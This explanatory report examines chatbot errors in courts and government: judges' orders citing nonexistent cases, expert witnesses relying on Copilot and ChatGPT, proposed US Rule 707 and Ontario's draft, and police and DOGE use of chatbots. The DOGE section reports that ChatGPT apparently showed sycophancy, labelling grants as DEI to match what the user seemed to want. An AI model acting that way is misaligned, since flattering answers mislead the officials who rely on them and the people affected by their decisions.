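Both judges removed the faulty text from public view. Grassley asked them to put it back so that the public could see the full history of each court's actions. Grassley (2025) was especially critical of Wingate, who had called the errors "clerical" and declined to explain them. In another case assigned to Wingate, a magistrate judge had recently ordered a lawyer to explain under oath how nonexistent authorities had got into a brief. Grassley asked Wingate how he distinguished the lawyer's errors from his own.

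Wingate replied that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to confirm information, not an error in legal reasoning. He refused to restore the order, and Neals defended removing his own. Both feared that someone, particularly a litigant without a lawyer, might cite the faulty text as law. The concern is reasonable, but the state had asked Wingate to restore the original as a superseded order, and a clear label would have removed most of the risk.

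Neals corrected Grassley on one point. Grassley had complained that the August opinion never mentioned the withdrawn one, but the court acknowledged in a footnote to the August opinion that it had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion". The footnote does not mention that the draft contained invented quotations or that ChatGPT was involved.

Grassley's request looks better in hindsight. When the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, reviewed Wingate's case in 2026, it worked from a copy of the first order that the state had attached to a later motion. In a footnote that Arrington quotes, the judges called themselves "grateful, and, indeed, lucky" to have it. CorMedix's lawyers had also attached the withdrawn opinion to their letter. The clerks' offices kept copies too, but the public could read the originals only because the parties who complained had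 filed them.

### What the two judges changed

Neals had banned his staff from using generative AI to research or draft opinions, but only verbally. He put the ban in writing, as a stopgap until the federal courts replace their interim guidance with formal rules, and strengthened his chambers' review of drafts. Wingate mentions no ban in his letter. A second law clerk now reviews every draft before it reaches him, and staff print each cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach it to the final draft.

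Wingate's printing rule is the better protection against invented cases, because nobody can print a nonexistent case such as *Cousins* from Westlaw. The rule would not catch an invented plaintiff or a misquoted statute, so the second clerk has to find those by comparing the draft with the file. Neals's intern had already broken his spoken ban on generative AI. A written ban is harder to overlook, but it doesn't help anyone detect a breach. The ban's scope is also unclear, because Neals distinguishes generative AI from ordinary research tools with AI built in, which he considers unavoidable. Both judges use citation-checking software that contains AI, and both have their clerks verify its results.

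Both chambers already had procedures that should have caught at least some of the errors, but they apparently had no way to stop an unreviewed draft from being filed. Requiring more review would not have helped in either case if the draft had still been filed without it. Wingate's printouts might incidentally prevent such filings, because a draft that arrives without them is visibly unfinished.

### The Mississippi case gets a new judge

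Wingate later blocked the Mississippi law with a preliminary injunction, a longer-lasting order. On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit vacated it and sent the case to a different judge, a power it describes as extraordinary and rarely uses. Judge Jerry Smith's opinion calls the proceedings "a botch job". His reasons included the errors in the July order and his view that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent. Judge Catharina Haynes joined only the final paragraph, which vacated the injunction and reassigned the case.

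At the hearing, one of the judges had asked whether the court could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed Wingate's decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. Such confidence would be difficult to justify, because a judge can sincerely believe that a false citation made no difference, but other people have only the written reasons, which include the citation.

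Williams (2026) reports in *Mississippi DEI ban in public schools can take effect* that the Fifth Circuit did not decide whether the law is constitutional, and that parts of it can now take effect. The teachers, students and parents who had sued therefore bore much of the harm, although the errors came from the judge's chambers. They might have lost the injunction anyway, because the Fifth Circuit found fault with the injunction's legal reasoning.

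The court imposed no sanction on Wingate, so losing the case is the most serious reported consequence for either judge. Both judges wrote that they had taken appropriate action over the staff member responsible.

### An order apparently drafted by the winning lawyer

American trial judges often save time by having the winning side's lawyer draft the order. Any invented case in the lawyer's argument can then pass straight into the ruling, as appears to have happened in a Georgia divorce.

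Nimat Shahid's husband divorced her in 2022 after serving her by publication, which means printing a notice instead of delivering the papers. Shahid had moved to Texas. In October 2023 she asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not made a reasonable effort to find her. His lawyer's response cited seven cases, none of which appears to exist. The trial judge rejected Shahid's request in an order that relied on two of those cases. The order appears from its text to have been prepared by the same lawyer.

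Shahid appealed and pointed out that the two cases were fictitious. The husband's brief did not address this and cited 15 cases of its own. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals found that seven of those 15 were also fictitious and four were real but irrelevant. The brief cited one of the fictitious cases to support a demand for legal fees. The court vacated the order, told the trial court to hold a new hearing and fined the husband's lawyer $2,500, the most its rules allow. It suspected AI use but made no finding about who or what had put the false cases into the order.

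The appeal court had no transcript of the trial court's hearing. When a transcript is missing, Georgia's courts normally presume that the trial judge followed the law, and the husband's lawyer relied on that rule. Watkins held that the two fictitious cases rebutted the presumption because the defect was visible in the order itself. If Shahid had not looked the cases up, the presumption would probably have protected the order.

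Willison (2025), in *Trial Court Decides Case Based On AI-Hallucinated Caselaw*, quotes the legal journalist Joe Patrice, who thought a busy judge would eventually approve one side's proposed order without checking it. Patrice imagined that the other side would be poor, have no lawyer, and not know enough to object.

### Three orders in India

In December 2024 the Bengaluru bench of India's Income Tax Appellate Tribunal ruled on whether tax was due when Buckeye Trust was set up with assets worth 6.69 billion rupees. The tribunal relied on four judgments. Singh (2025) reported in the *Hindustan Times* that none of them existed. According to SpicyIP's *Phantom Precedents* (2025), two were entirely invented, one combined an invented name with the citation of a different case, and one citation led to a case on an irrelevant point. An invented name with a real citation is particularly easy to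 miss, because anyone who looks up only the citation will find a real judgment.

The tribunal withdrew the order of its own accord eight days later, blaming "inadvertent errors". A2Z Taxcorp's *ChatGPT hallucinations* cites two unnamed people who attributed the citations to ChatGPT, but it does not establish whether the tribunal's staff or one of the parties had used it. The trust then found that the tribunal member who had written the withdrawn order was due to rehear the case. Fearing bias, it asked the Karnataka High Court to delay the hearing. By the time the High Court ruled, the tribunal's president had moved the case to another bench, according to Moneylife's *'AI-driven' Tribunal Order Sparks Bias Fears*.

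India's Supreme Court has since dealt with two similar orders. On 2 July 2026 it sent back a decision by the National Company Law Tribunal to open insolvency proceedings against Essel Infraprojects at a bank's request. TrustBridge's *Non-existent citations, real consequences* recounts that the tribunal had cited three judgments that do not exist and attributed nonexistent paragraphs to two real ones. An invented paragraph in a real judgment is harder to catch than an invented judgment, because the checker has to open the judgment and look for the passage.

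In the other order, an official imposed a penalty in October 2025. The Gujarat High Court dismissed an appeal against it in January 2026. The appellant then told the Supreme Court that AI had generated several of the judgments and articles cited in the order. The judges looked up each one, according to the text published by the law reporter Supreme Court Cases, and found that the official had relied on case law that did not exist or had fake citations. They considered it unnecessary to examine the merits.

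### Who noticed, and how long it took

In most of these cases, one of the parties pointed out the errors. Parties also often catch fake cases in lawyers' filings, although judges sometimes find those themselves, as Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports. A filing goes to an opponent and a judge before anyone acts on it, but an order takes effect once the judge issues it, and the winning side has little reason to look for mistakes in it.

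| Text | First known objector | Time uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Mississippi order, first version | The state's lawyers | 3 days |
| Buckeye Trust order | Not known | 8 days |
| CorMedix opinion | The company's lawyers | 23 days |
| Gujarat penalty order | The person penalised | More than 3 months |
| Shahid order | The wife, on appeal | More than 11 months |
| *Cousins* citation in the corrected Mississippi order | A news site | About 15 months |

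Except in Buckeye, the errors that were removed quickly included some that a party could recognise without research. Mississippi's lawyers knew whom they were defending and who had sued, and CorMedix's lawyers knew what their opponents had accused the company of saying. A false precedent is harder to recognise because lawyers have to look it up. Mississippi's lawyers got the wrong parties removed within days, but the false precedent *Cousins* remained.

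If CorMedix's lawyers had said nothing, an appeal probably wouldn't have exposed the errors soon. A defendant in an American federal court generally can't appeal a refusal to dismiss until the case is over, and many cases settle first. Meanwhile, other courts could have cited the opinion, with its invented quotations and reversed outcomes. Even an appeal may not undo the result. The Gujarat High Court left a penalty in place although the order imposing it contained fake citations.

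These cases can't show how often parties miss such errors, because an order that nobody checks never joins the list.

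## Can a chatbot's answer be evidence or expert opinion in court?

Chatbot answers also reach judges through witnesses. Lawyers hire experts to calculate losses, explain accidents or summarise research, and some experts now use a chatbot for part of that work. No US federal rule forbids this, but the expert's opinion still has to be reliable. In cases from New York, Minnesota and Texas, using a chatbot badly damaged an expert's credibility. The law is less clear when a party offers a chatbot's answer with no expert to explain it. A committee of the US federal courts has studied this question for about three years without adopting a rule.

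### What an expert has to show

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a witness give opinions on specialised matters if knowledge, skill, experience, training or education qualifies the witness to do so. The party offering the opinion must also persuade the judge that, more likely than not, the opinion:

- will help the judge or jury;
- rests on sufficient facts or data;
- comes from reliable principles and methods; and
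- applies them reliably to the facts of the case.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court suggested that judges assessing a method consider whether it can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer-reviewed and published, how often it errs, whether any standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it. Some state courts, including New York's, use an older test based only on general acceptance in the field.

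These questions suit a laboratory test, which does one job in much the same way each time. A chatbot answers questions about almost anything, so it has no single error rate, and its accuracy on one kind of question is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. Its answers to the same question can also vary, and it gives no dependable account of its reasoning. Still, if somebody tested one fixed version on one narrow kind of question, that version might do better under *Daubert* on such questions than a human expert whose error rate nobody has measured.

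Hearsay rules generally bar out-of-court statements that a party offers as proof of what they assert. The federal rule covers statements by a person, so it doesn't cover a chatbot's own answers. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, also gives a practical reason not to treat AI output as hearsay. The remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Furman's committee, which drafts the federal evidence rules, therefore treats AI output mainly as a problem of reliability. If a chatbot repeats what somebody wrote on a web page, a court might still have to deal with that person's statement as hearsay.

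### A damages estimate that the expert couldn't explain

The Surrogate's Court of Saratoga County, New York, decided *Matter of Weber* on 10 October 2024. In that case, a son accused his aunt of misusing property held in a trust. Charles Ranson, an expert on trusts, had to estimate what she would owe if she had sold the property in 2008 instead of 2022. He lacked relevant real estate experience, according to Expert Witness Profiler's *Trust and Estate Expert Witness' Copilot-Generated Damage Estimate Rejected*.

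Accounts differ on how much Ranson relied on Microsoft's Copilot. He used it to cross-check his calculations according to ABA Journal's *When queried by judge, chatbot had less faith in its output*, to estimate the damages according to Expert Witness Profiler, and to draft his report according to Super Lawyers' *How AI Evidence Is Changing Expert Testimony*. He could not remember what he had asked Copilot or explain what sources it uses and how it uses them. The court found his testimony not credible, partly for those reasons, and rejected an estimate that the son needed to prove his loss.

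The missing prompt was a serious problem even though the court did not find that Copilot had invented anything. Without the prompt, the aunt's lawyers could not repeat the exercise or check whether the question had favoured the son. Even a cross-check needs a source that is reliable for the purpose, because agreement between two figures adds little if nobody knows where the second came from.

Judge Jonathan Schopf himself also asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for use in court, and it replied that calculations in legal matters "need to meet strict standards". This was a weak test of Ranson's figures, because Copilot would probably have given a similar warning about a correct sum. Recalculating the estimate from ordinary financial records would have been a better test. The judge already had good reason to doubt the figures, because Ranson, the expert, couldn't explain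 his own evidence.

### Two articles that did not exist

A Minnesota law restricts spreading deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, video or audio) with the aim of hurting a candidate or influencing an election. Christopher Kohls and Mary Franson challenged the law as a violation of free speech and asked a federal court to block it. To defend it, the state's attorney general filed statements from two experts, including Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies AI and misinformation.

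Hancock had written out his points and asked GPT-4o to turn them into paragraphs, according to the law firm Dechert (2024). He had put "cite" in brackets beside each point to remind himself to add a reference later. GPT-4o replaced these reminders with references, and Hancock did not notice that two of the articles did not exist and a third had the wrong authors.

In her January 2025 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs' Motion to Exclude*, Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota accepted that Hancock's false references were an innocent mistake. She still excluded his statement, because he had signed it under penalty of perjury and citing false references "shatters his credibility with this Court". She was troubled that Hancock normally checks references with software for his academic articles but had not done so for a court. Hancock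 stood by every point he had made, and the attorney general offered a corrected version, but Provinzino refused to consider that too.

In *Kohls*, Provinzino did not carry out a full *Daubert* analysis, because courts relax the rules of evidence when deciding whether to block a law temporarily. She considered the expert's competence, personal knowledge and credibility, and said she did not fault him for using AI in research. The ruling therefore concerns a failure to verify, and it leaves open whether a properly checked opinion that began as a chatbot's draft would satisfy Rule 702.

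The ruling did Minnesota little harm. Esquire Deposition Solutions' *AI Expert's Report Deemed Unreliable Due to "Hallucinations" Within* reports that the court excluded Hancock's evidence but kept that of the state's other expert, and denied the request to block the law the same day. The ruling may have a larger effect on how lawyers prepare witnesses. The attorney general's office had not known about the false references. Provinzino suggested that lawyers, who must make reasonable inquiries before filing anything, may now have to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and how they checked the results.

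### "Show how 3M is 0% at fault"

The Texas case involved much heavier use. In 2020 an explosion at Watson Grinding, a factory in Houston, killed three people and destroyed roughly 200 homes. Federal investigators traced it to a leaking welding hose. Homeowners sued the manufacturer 3M, among others, alleging that it had not properly serviced the factory's gas detection system. 3M hired an expert named Autenrieth to defend its conduct.

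One of the plaintiffs' lawyers came across a five-page document that looked AI-generated. Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026) reports that Autenrieth's deposition, his questioning under oath before trial, stopped for three hours while he gathered his ChatGPT logs, which ran to 350 pages. Koebler (2026), in *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*, quotes prompts in which Autenrieth asked for "an exceptional expert witness report" defending 3M's standard of care and told ChatGPT to show that the company bore no fault. The plaintiffs claimed that ChatGPT had created more than 80% of the report, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*.

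3M tried to disqualify its own expert. The plaintiffs then called him to the stand themselves to make him explain how he had written the report. The trial ended with an award of $61.5 million and 3M bearing 30% of the fault. It is impossible to tell how much the logs contributed to that result, since the plaintiffs also had a case about the gas detectors.

Paid experts felt pressure to favour their clients long before chatbots existed. An expert who privately decided to clear 3M and wrote the whole report himself might have left no record of that decision, but Autenrieth typed his into ChatGPT. He also uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked, "what am I looking at?" He may have had an innocent reason, such as testing the software, but the question makes it hard to believe that the report's technical judgments came from his own knowledge.

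### Does it help if an expert adopts the answer?

In principle, an expert who adopts a chatbot's answer solves the problem of the missing author, because the other side then has somebody to question. Experts have long relied on other people's work. AICPA & CIMA, which represent accountants, published a comparison of AI with the staff who assist a forensic accountant. The accountant who testifies must verify the staff's work, understand how it feeds into the conclusion and be able to explain it at trial. On this view, experts may use AI but should testify only to opinions they fully understand and hold as their own.

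This works if the expert could defend the opinion without the chatbot's answer. Suppose an accountant has a chatbot write a formula for lost rent, works through several years by hand and gets the same totals. She can explain every figure, and the chatbot has only saved her time. Ranson could not explain whatever Copilot had given him, so he added no knowledge by adopting it. Hancock could have defended his opinions, but not the references he cited for them.

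The comparison with staff also has a limit, because a lawyer can usually question a junior accountant whose work is in doubt. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), which Furman summarises, the US Supreme Court held that a prosecution expert violated a criminal defendant's right to confront witnesses by passing on an absent analyst's statements about a drug test. That right concerns human witnesses, so the ruling probably doesn't extend to chatbots. An expert who passes on a chatbot's answer raises a similar difficulty, though, because the expert can answer questions only about what they know themselves.

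Under Rule 702, an expert's own trust in a tool isn't enough to justify relying on it. Drug and Device Law Blog's *Who Is the Expert When Expert Witnesses Use AI* (2026) quotes a ruling against an expert who had relied on "his own untested conclusion" that his computer model suited the facts. Rule 703 lets experts use material that would be inadmissible by itself, but only if others in the field would reasonably rely on it. So an engineer who adopts a chatbot's explanation of an explosion has to show why it is reasonable for engineers to rely on a chatbot for that.

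When an expert consults a chatbot may also matter. Justice Peter Lauwers of the Court of Appeal for Ontario cites a 2025 MIT study in which people who started with AI often could not explain the answer minutes later. Wilbur (2026) reports in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that the judge has seen the same thing in lawyers he questions. An expert who forms a view before consulting a chatbot is therefore likely to cope better with cross-examination than one who starts with its answer and later agrees with it.

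### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to a witness's testimony. It doesn't clearly apply if a party offers AI output directly, or through a technician who typed in a question and printed the answer. Proposed Rule 707 would cover those cases. The May 2025 draft, as Law360 quotes it, applied to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert and that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness gave it. A judge could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The draft exempted basic scientific instruments.

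The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the draft outright, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. In May 2026 the committee rewrote it to cover "artificial intelligence" instead of anything machine-generated, so that nobody would apply it to faxes or emails. The new draft writes out the four requirements and requires the party to give the other side reasonable notice. The party will ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances other proof could be enough, such as validation tests showing a low error rate.

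A single printed answer from a consumer chatbot would be hard to admit under this draft because it comes with no evidence that the system is reliable. Under the committee's explanatory note, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, whether independent evaluators have had access to it, and whether others can reproduce or audit the output. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party has not shown a reliable method, unless testing shows that it is reliable.

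The draft is much narrower than its subject suggests. It would not have applied in *Weber*, *Kohls* or the 3M trial, because each party offered the material through an expert, and the New York and Texas cases were not in federal court. It would not cover a judge's own queries about what a word means, since those are not evidence from a party. It also would not cover an ordinary account of events in a police report written with ChatGPT, because an officer would not need to be an expert to give it. Its definition of AI, taken from a 2020 statute, covers systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" and doesn't mention generating text, so it would probably include a chatbot's damages estimate but might not include its summary of a document.

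Supporters of proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 argue that a party should not avoid the tests for experts by offering AI output without one. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* endorses the rule because AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties already offer AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Facial recognition evidence, for example, could be offered this way.

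The rule's opponents disagree about what is wrong with it. The American Bar Association considers it redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) predicts that it would encourage unreliable evidence. That worry is reasonable because the rule describes how to do without an expert, but the new draft largely addresses it by normally requiring one. Other critics wanted standards written for machines. In testimony collected in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026), they object that Rule 702 uses the vocabulary of human experts, which judges would have to translate for algorithms. The committee replied that separate standards would subject the same output to different tests depending on whether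 an expert presents it.

The strongest objection in the case of chatbots is that the problem may hardly exist yet. A witness at the same hearing had found no case in which a party offered a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert. The documented problems have come from experts, whom courts can already control.

Rule 707 was not in force in December 2026, and its prospects looked poor. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reported that the committee decided in May not to seek comments on the new draft, and that the body above it took no action in June. The committee scheduled a symposium for October on whether the rule is needed. In November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. If they revive it, the new draft will need another round of comments.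 Furman told the committee that a related rule on deepfakes could not take effect before December 2028 even if it was published that summer. On the same timetable, Rule 707 could not take effect before December 2029.

### Ontario's alternative

Ontario is preparing a rule that focuses on how a party got the answer. The province's Civil Rules Committee, which Lauwers chairs, has sent a draft to the attorney general, and Lauwers expected revised text in November 2026. According to Wilbur, the proposal covers any evidence that a party acknowledges AI produced, wholly or in part. The court could ask the party to identify the system, its training data and the prompts, and to support the output's validity and reliability. If the court found that material was undisclosed AI-generated content, it would presume the material inadmissible.

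| | Rule 707, May 2026 draft | Ontario's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | AI output offered without an expert | Acknowledged AI output, with a separate rule for undisclosed output |
| Proof of reliability | Rule 702's four requirements, ordinarily through an expert | Support for validity and reliability, if the court asks |
| Prompts | Not mentioned in the rule | Disclosure at the judge's discretion |
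| Undisclosed AI content | Left to other rules | Presumed inadmissible |

The wording of a prompt can skew the answer. Lauwers gives the example of asking AI to compare a worker's productivity with that of colleagues, or to compare the worker's *lack* of productivity, which invites a worse report on the same person. But prompts can also reveal a party's legal strategy, which privilege may protect, so Ontario's draft wouldn't give the other side an automatic right to see them. A party could keep its prompts private, but the judge might then refuse to admit the evidence.

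Unlike Rule 707, the Ontario proposal does not appear to depend on whether an expert is present, so it could cover evidence like Ranson's and Autenrieth's. Ranson could not have supplied his prompt, because he had forgotten it. Autenrieth's prompts were discovered only because a lawyer had noticed a suspicious document. Under the proposal, an Ontario judge could ask for such prompts as soon as a party acknowledged using AI.

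## Which agencies and police forces have acted on chatbot answers?

Police forces and agencies seldom publish their exchanges with chatbots, so proof usually comes from inspectors, lawsuits or camera footage. Four of the five cases below have good evidence of chatbot use. In the fifth, a judge inferred it from a citation to a nonexistent court case.

| Who used it | Chatbot | What the answer supplied | Evidence of use |
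|---|---|---|---|
| West Midlands Police | Copilot | Facts about visiting football fans | An interviewee's account, then the chief constable's written admission |
| A US immigration agent | ChatGPT | The narrative of a use-of-force report | Body camera video |
| US cost-cutting staff (DOGE) | ChatGPT | Labels and reasons for cancelling grants | Saved prompts and sworn testimony |
| Mason City schools, Iowa | ChatGPT | Whether a book depicts a sex act | The district's own account |
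| US Justice Department | Unknown | Apparently, a precedent | A judge's inference |

Proof that an official used a chatbot doesn't show which errors came from it. In both policing cases, the source of the errors is still partly unclear.

### A football match that never took place

On 6 November 2025 the Birmingham football club Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv with no visiting supporters. Three weeks earlier the city's Safety Advisory Group, which advises the council on events at sports grounds, had decided that Maccabi fans should get no tickets. West Midlands Police had recommended this. The force had at first planned for the fans to attend, but changed its mind largely because of disorder in Amsterdam when Maccabi played Ajax there in November 2024.

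The decision caused an outcry, and the group's chair asked the police to set out their evidence in writing. The resulting report, for a meeting on 24 October, said that Maccabi's most recent UK match had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, examined the affair for the home secretary. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, reports that somebody from the force told his inspectors the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, and called it "an AI hallucination".

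The force took some time to admit this publicly. On 1 December Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, told a committee of MPs that the match had never happened, as The Jewish Chronicle reported. Craig Guildford, the chief constable, told the same committee that the error came from "social media scraping". On 6 January he said it came from a Google search and that his force did not use AI, but six days later he wrote to correct himself.

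The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) concluded that Guildford had not misled MPs on purpose, because nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence. Others in the force knew by 6 January. The officer's use of Copilot also seems to have been unauthorised, which gave whoever was responsible a reason to keep quiet.

Guildford has since stepped down, according to Hello Rayo's *West Midlands Police respond to Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban report*. The police watchdog is investigating him for gross misconduct, and three other officers are under investigation, according to Jewish News' *Ex-police chief and three other officers under investigation*.

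### Did Copilot cause the ban?

The West Ham match cannot explain the original decision, which the group made on 16 October, a week before the report containing the match was written. The report still mattered because the chair had said the group would treat it as "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue", and the ban stayed in place.

Copilot had probably affected the police's case before then. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. Some of these claims were in a letter a senior officer sent to the group's chair on 10 October, six days before the decision. The letter claimed that "people were thrown into the river" and that the disorder had been "well organised and targeted towards Muslim communities". The MPs did not say which of the letter's claims came from Copilot.

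The later report misleadingly blamed Maccabi fans for throwing "innocent members of the public" into the river. Dutch police told Cooke's inspectors that one person had gone into a canal. He was a Maccabi supporter, and members of a pro-Palestinian group had apparently thrown him in.

People made some of the report's mistakes without using a chatbot. The report said that 5,000 officers had been deployed in Amsterdam, while Dutch commanders put the number at 1,200. Guildford later called the higher figure a "professional assumption". The Dutch remembered mentioning 5,000 officers to the British force, but about a match in Paris. Nobody can check what the Dutch said on the video call, because the British officer turned his handwritten notes into an email and then threw the notes away.

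Both inquiries blamed confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits what one already believes. Cooke listed eight inaccurate statements in the report, most of which exaggerated how dangerous the visiting fans had been. Officers who already expected trouble had little reason to question an answer that supported their view. The wording of their questions to Copilot might also have encouraged such answers, but those questions are not public.

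The force might well have recommended the ban without Copilot. It had real intelligence of danger, including calls for some people in Birmingham to "arm themselves" before the match. It had also heard directly from the Dutch police that they never wanted Maccabi to play in Amsterdam again. The evidence shows at most that Copilot added false details to a case the police were already building.

Those errors should have been easy to catch. A list of Maccabi's fixtures would have exposed the error about the West Ham match, and official Dutch reports were available to check the claims about the disorder. But some of the report's contents bypassed the force's intelligence staff, and the officer in charge of intelligence for the match didn't help write it. The advisory group didn't challenge the claims because its members took them to be police information, and the report gave no indication that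 any of them came from a chatbot.

### A use-of-force report from one sentence and some pictures

In November 2025, federal judge Sara Ellis issued a 223-page opinion on the conduct of immigration agents during a crackdown in the Chicago area. A two-sentence footnote discussed ChatGPT. According to Lauer (2025), in *ICE agents using AI ‘may explain the inaccuracy of these reports’*, Ellis had seen body camera video of an agent giving ChatGPT a brief sentence of description and several images, and asking it to compile the narrative for a use-of-force report.

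Ellis had found differences between the agents' official accounts and the camera footage. She wrote that the use of ChatGPT undermined the agents' credibility and "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports". The video is strong evidence that one agent used ChatGPT, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT introduced the inaccuracies, since an agent can write a false report without ChatGPT. It also doesn't show how many other agents used it.

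This was still an unusually bad task to give a chatbot. American courts judge whether force was justified by whether it was objectively reasonable, and they rely heavily on what the particular officer perceived at the time, which the report is supposed to record. ChatGPT had only one sentence about what the agent perceived, so it had to fill the gaps with whatever usually appears in such accounts. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, told Lauer that giving a chatbot so little amounts to "begging it to make up facts". Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor, warned that the result is the model's version of what should have happened.

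An account written this way is also harder to check than a football fixture. Footage can show whether a protester moved towards the agent, but only the agent can say whether they felt threatened, and the agent had left the writing to ChatGPT. Police departments can buy software that drafts reports from body-camera recordings, but it mostly uses the audio because the companies that sell it have said that programs using the images are not effective enough.

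Agents write use-of-force reports after the event, and supervisors and judges then use them to decide whether to accept the agent's explanation. In Chicago the agents had cameras running, so Ellis could compare the reports with the footage. Without it, she would probably not have learned about the use of ChatGPT.

### "Does the following relate at all to DEI?"

Other officials have used chatbots to sort through a long list and pick out what to keep and what to remove. The largest documented example involves the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US federal agency that funds work in subjects such as history and literature. In early 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NEH staff rated each grant made since January 2021 high, medium or low for DEI and related themes, or "N/A" if it had no connection to them.

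The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had set up to cut spending, then took over. It sent Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, who had no experience of government, grant administration or judging work in the humanities. Fox gave ChatGPT the description of each of the 1,162 grants that the staff had rated "N/A", according to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026), which groups representing scholars filed ten months into their lawsuit over the cancelled grants.

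Judge Colleen McMahon's opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) quotes the prompt, which began, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The prompt then asked for a factual answer of under 120 characters, starting with "Yes" or "No" and including a brief explanation. Fox did not define DEI and admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. He gave ChatGPT only each grant's short description from a spreadsheet, not its full application.

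Some of the answers were strange:

- A project to recover damaged ancient writings attributed to Moses counted as DEI because it would shed light on Jewish thought.
- A history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes counted as DEI too. ChatGPT's explanation summarised the project, mentioned nothing about diversity, and ended with the hashtag "#DEI".
- A study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs received the same label, although opposing that persecution had been the policy of both parties, including in Trump's first term.
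- So did a project to digitise anatomical flap books, on the ground that it promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts".

The Authors Guild quotes a passage, apparently from McMahon's opinion, suggesting that ChatGPT gave the answers the user seemed to want. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the view revealed in a user's question. Sycophancy may have played a part, but the wording of the question alone could explain many of the results. It asked whether a grant related "at all" to diversity, as almost any project about people does, and its 120-character limit left no room to say that the connection was weak. ChatGPT also appears to have answered "No" for roughly a third of the grants, since neither it nor the staff flagged about 400 of them.

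Some of the labels were correct by Fox's standard, which counted any grant about a particular ethnicity, culture, race, gender or religion as DEI. When lawyers asked him about a documentary on the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans in 1873, he defended the label because the film focused on a specific race. ChatGPT had given much the same reason. A better chatbot with the same prompt might not have labeled the plastics project DEI, but Fox would probably still have wanted to cancel the film.

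### How much did ChatGPT's labels matter?

Fox combined ChatGPT's labels with the staff's ratings to produce a list of 1,057 "DEI" grants. He and Cavanaugh then turned to the roughly 400 grants that nobody had flagged, and treated them as wasteful unless they fitted the administration's priorities. DOGE cancelled more than 1,400 grants and spared about 40, according to the American Council of Learned Societies.

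A "No" from ChatGPT therefore gave a grant little protection. Grants that got a "Yes" had almost no chance of a reprieve, because Fox and Cavanaugh did not let the agency's leaders take DEI grants off the list. If all the spared grants came from the 400 without a label, as that rule implies, about nine in ten of those were cancelled too. ChatGPT may have mainly supplied written reasons for cancellations that DOGE wanted anyway. Fox testified that he used it "to highlight why [a] grant may relate to DEI", which is closer to asking for a justification than a decision.

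Fox copied ChatGPT's sentences word for word into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale" and sent the spreadsheet to the NEH, where officials might have stopped the cancellations. Michael McDonald, the acting chairman, didn't know that a chatbot had written the rationales. He replied that the projects his staff had rated "N/A" were "harmless when it comes to promoting DEI", and recommended continuing any project whose rationale showed no DEI component. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice about the "N/A" projects.

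McDonald read the rationales as though someone at DOGE had considered each project. He later testified that many of them made no sense to him and that ChatGPT was not an appropriate way to pick grants for cancellation. He might have objected more strongly in April 2025 if he had known that DOGE was using ChatGPT, although he also believed the decision was DOGE's.

The scholars who lost their money knew even less. Their letters bore McDonald's signature, which Fox had inserted, and cited an executive order that did not mention the NEH. The prompts became public only because the scholars sued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, the government resisted handing over anything beyond the agency's official file and allegedly refused to search DOGE's records, until the court overruled it in December 2025. Since nobody at the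 NEH knew about ChatGPT, the agency's file would probably not have shown that it was used.

### "The devil made me do it"

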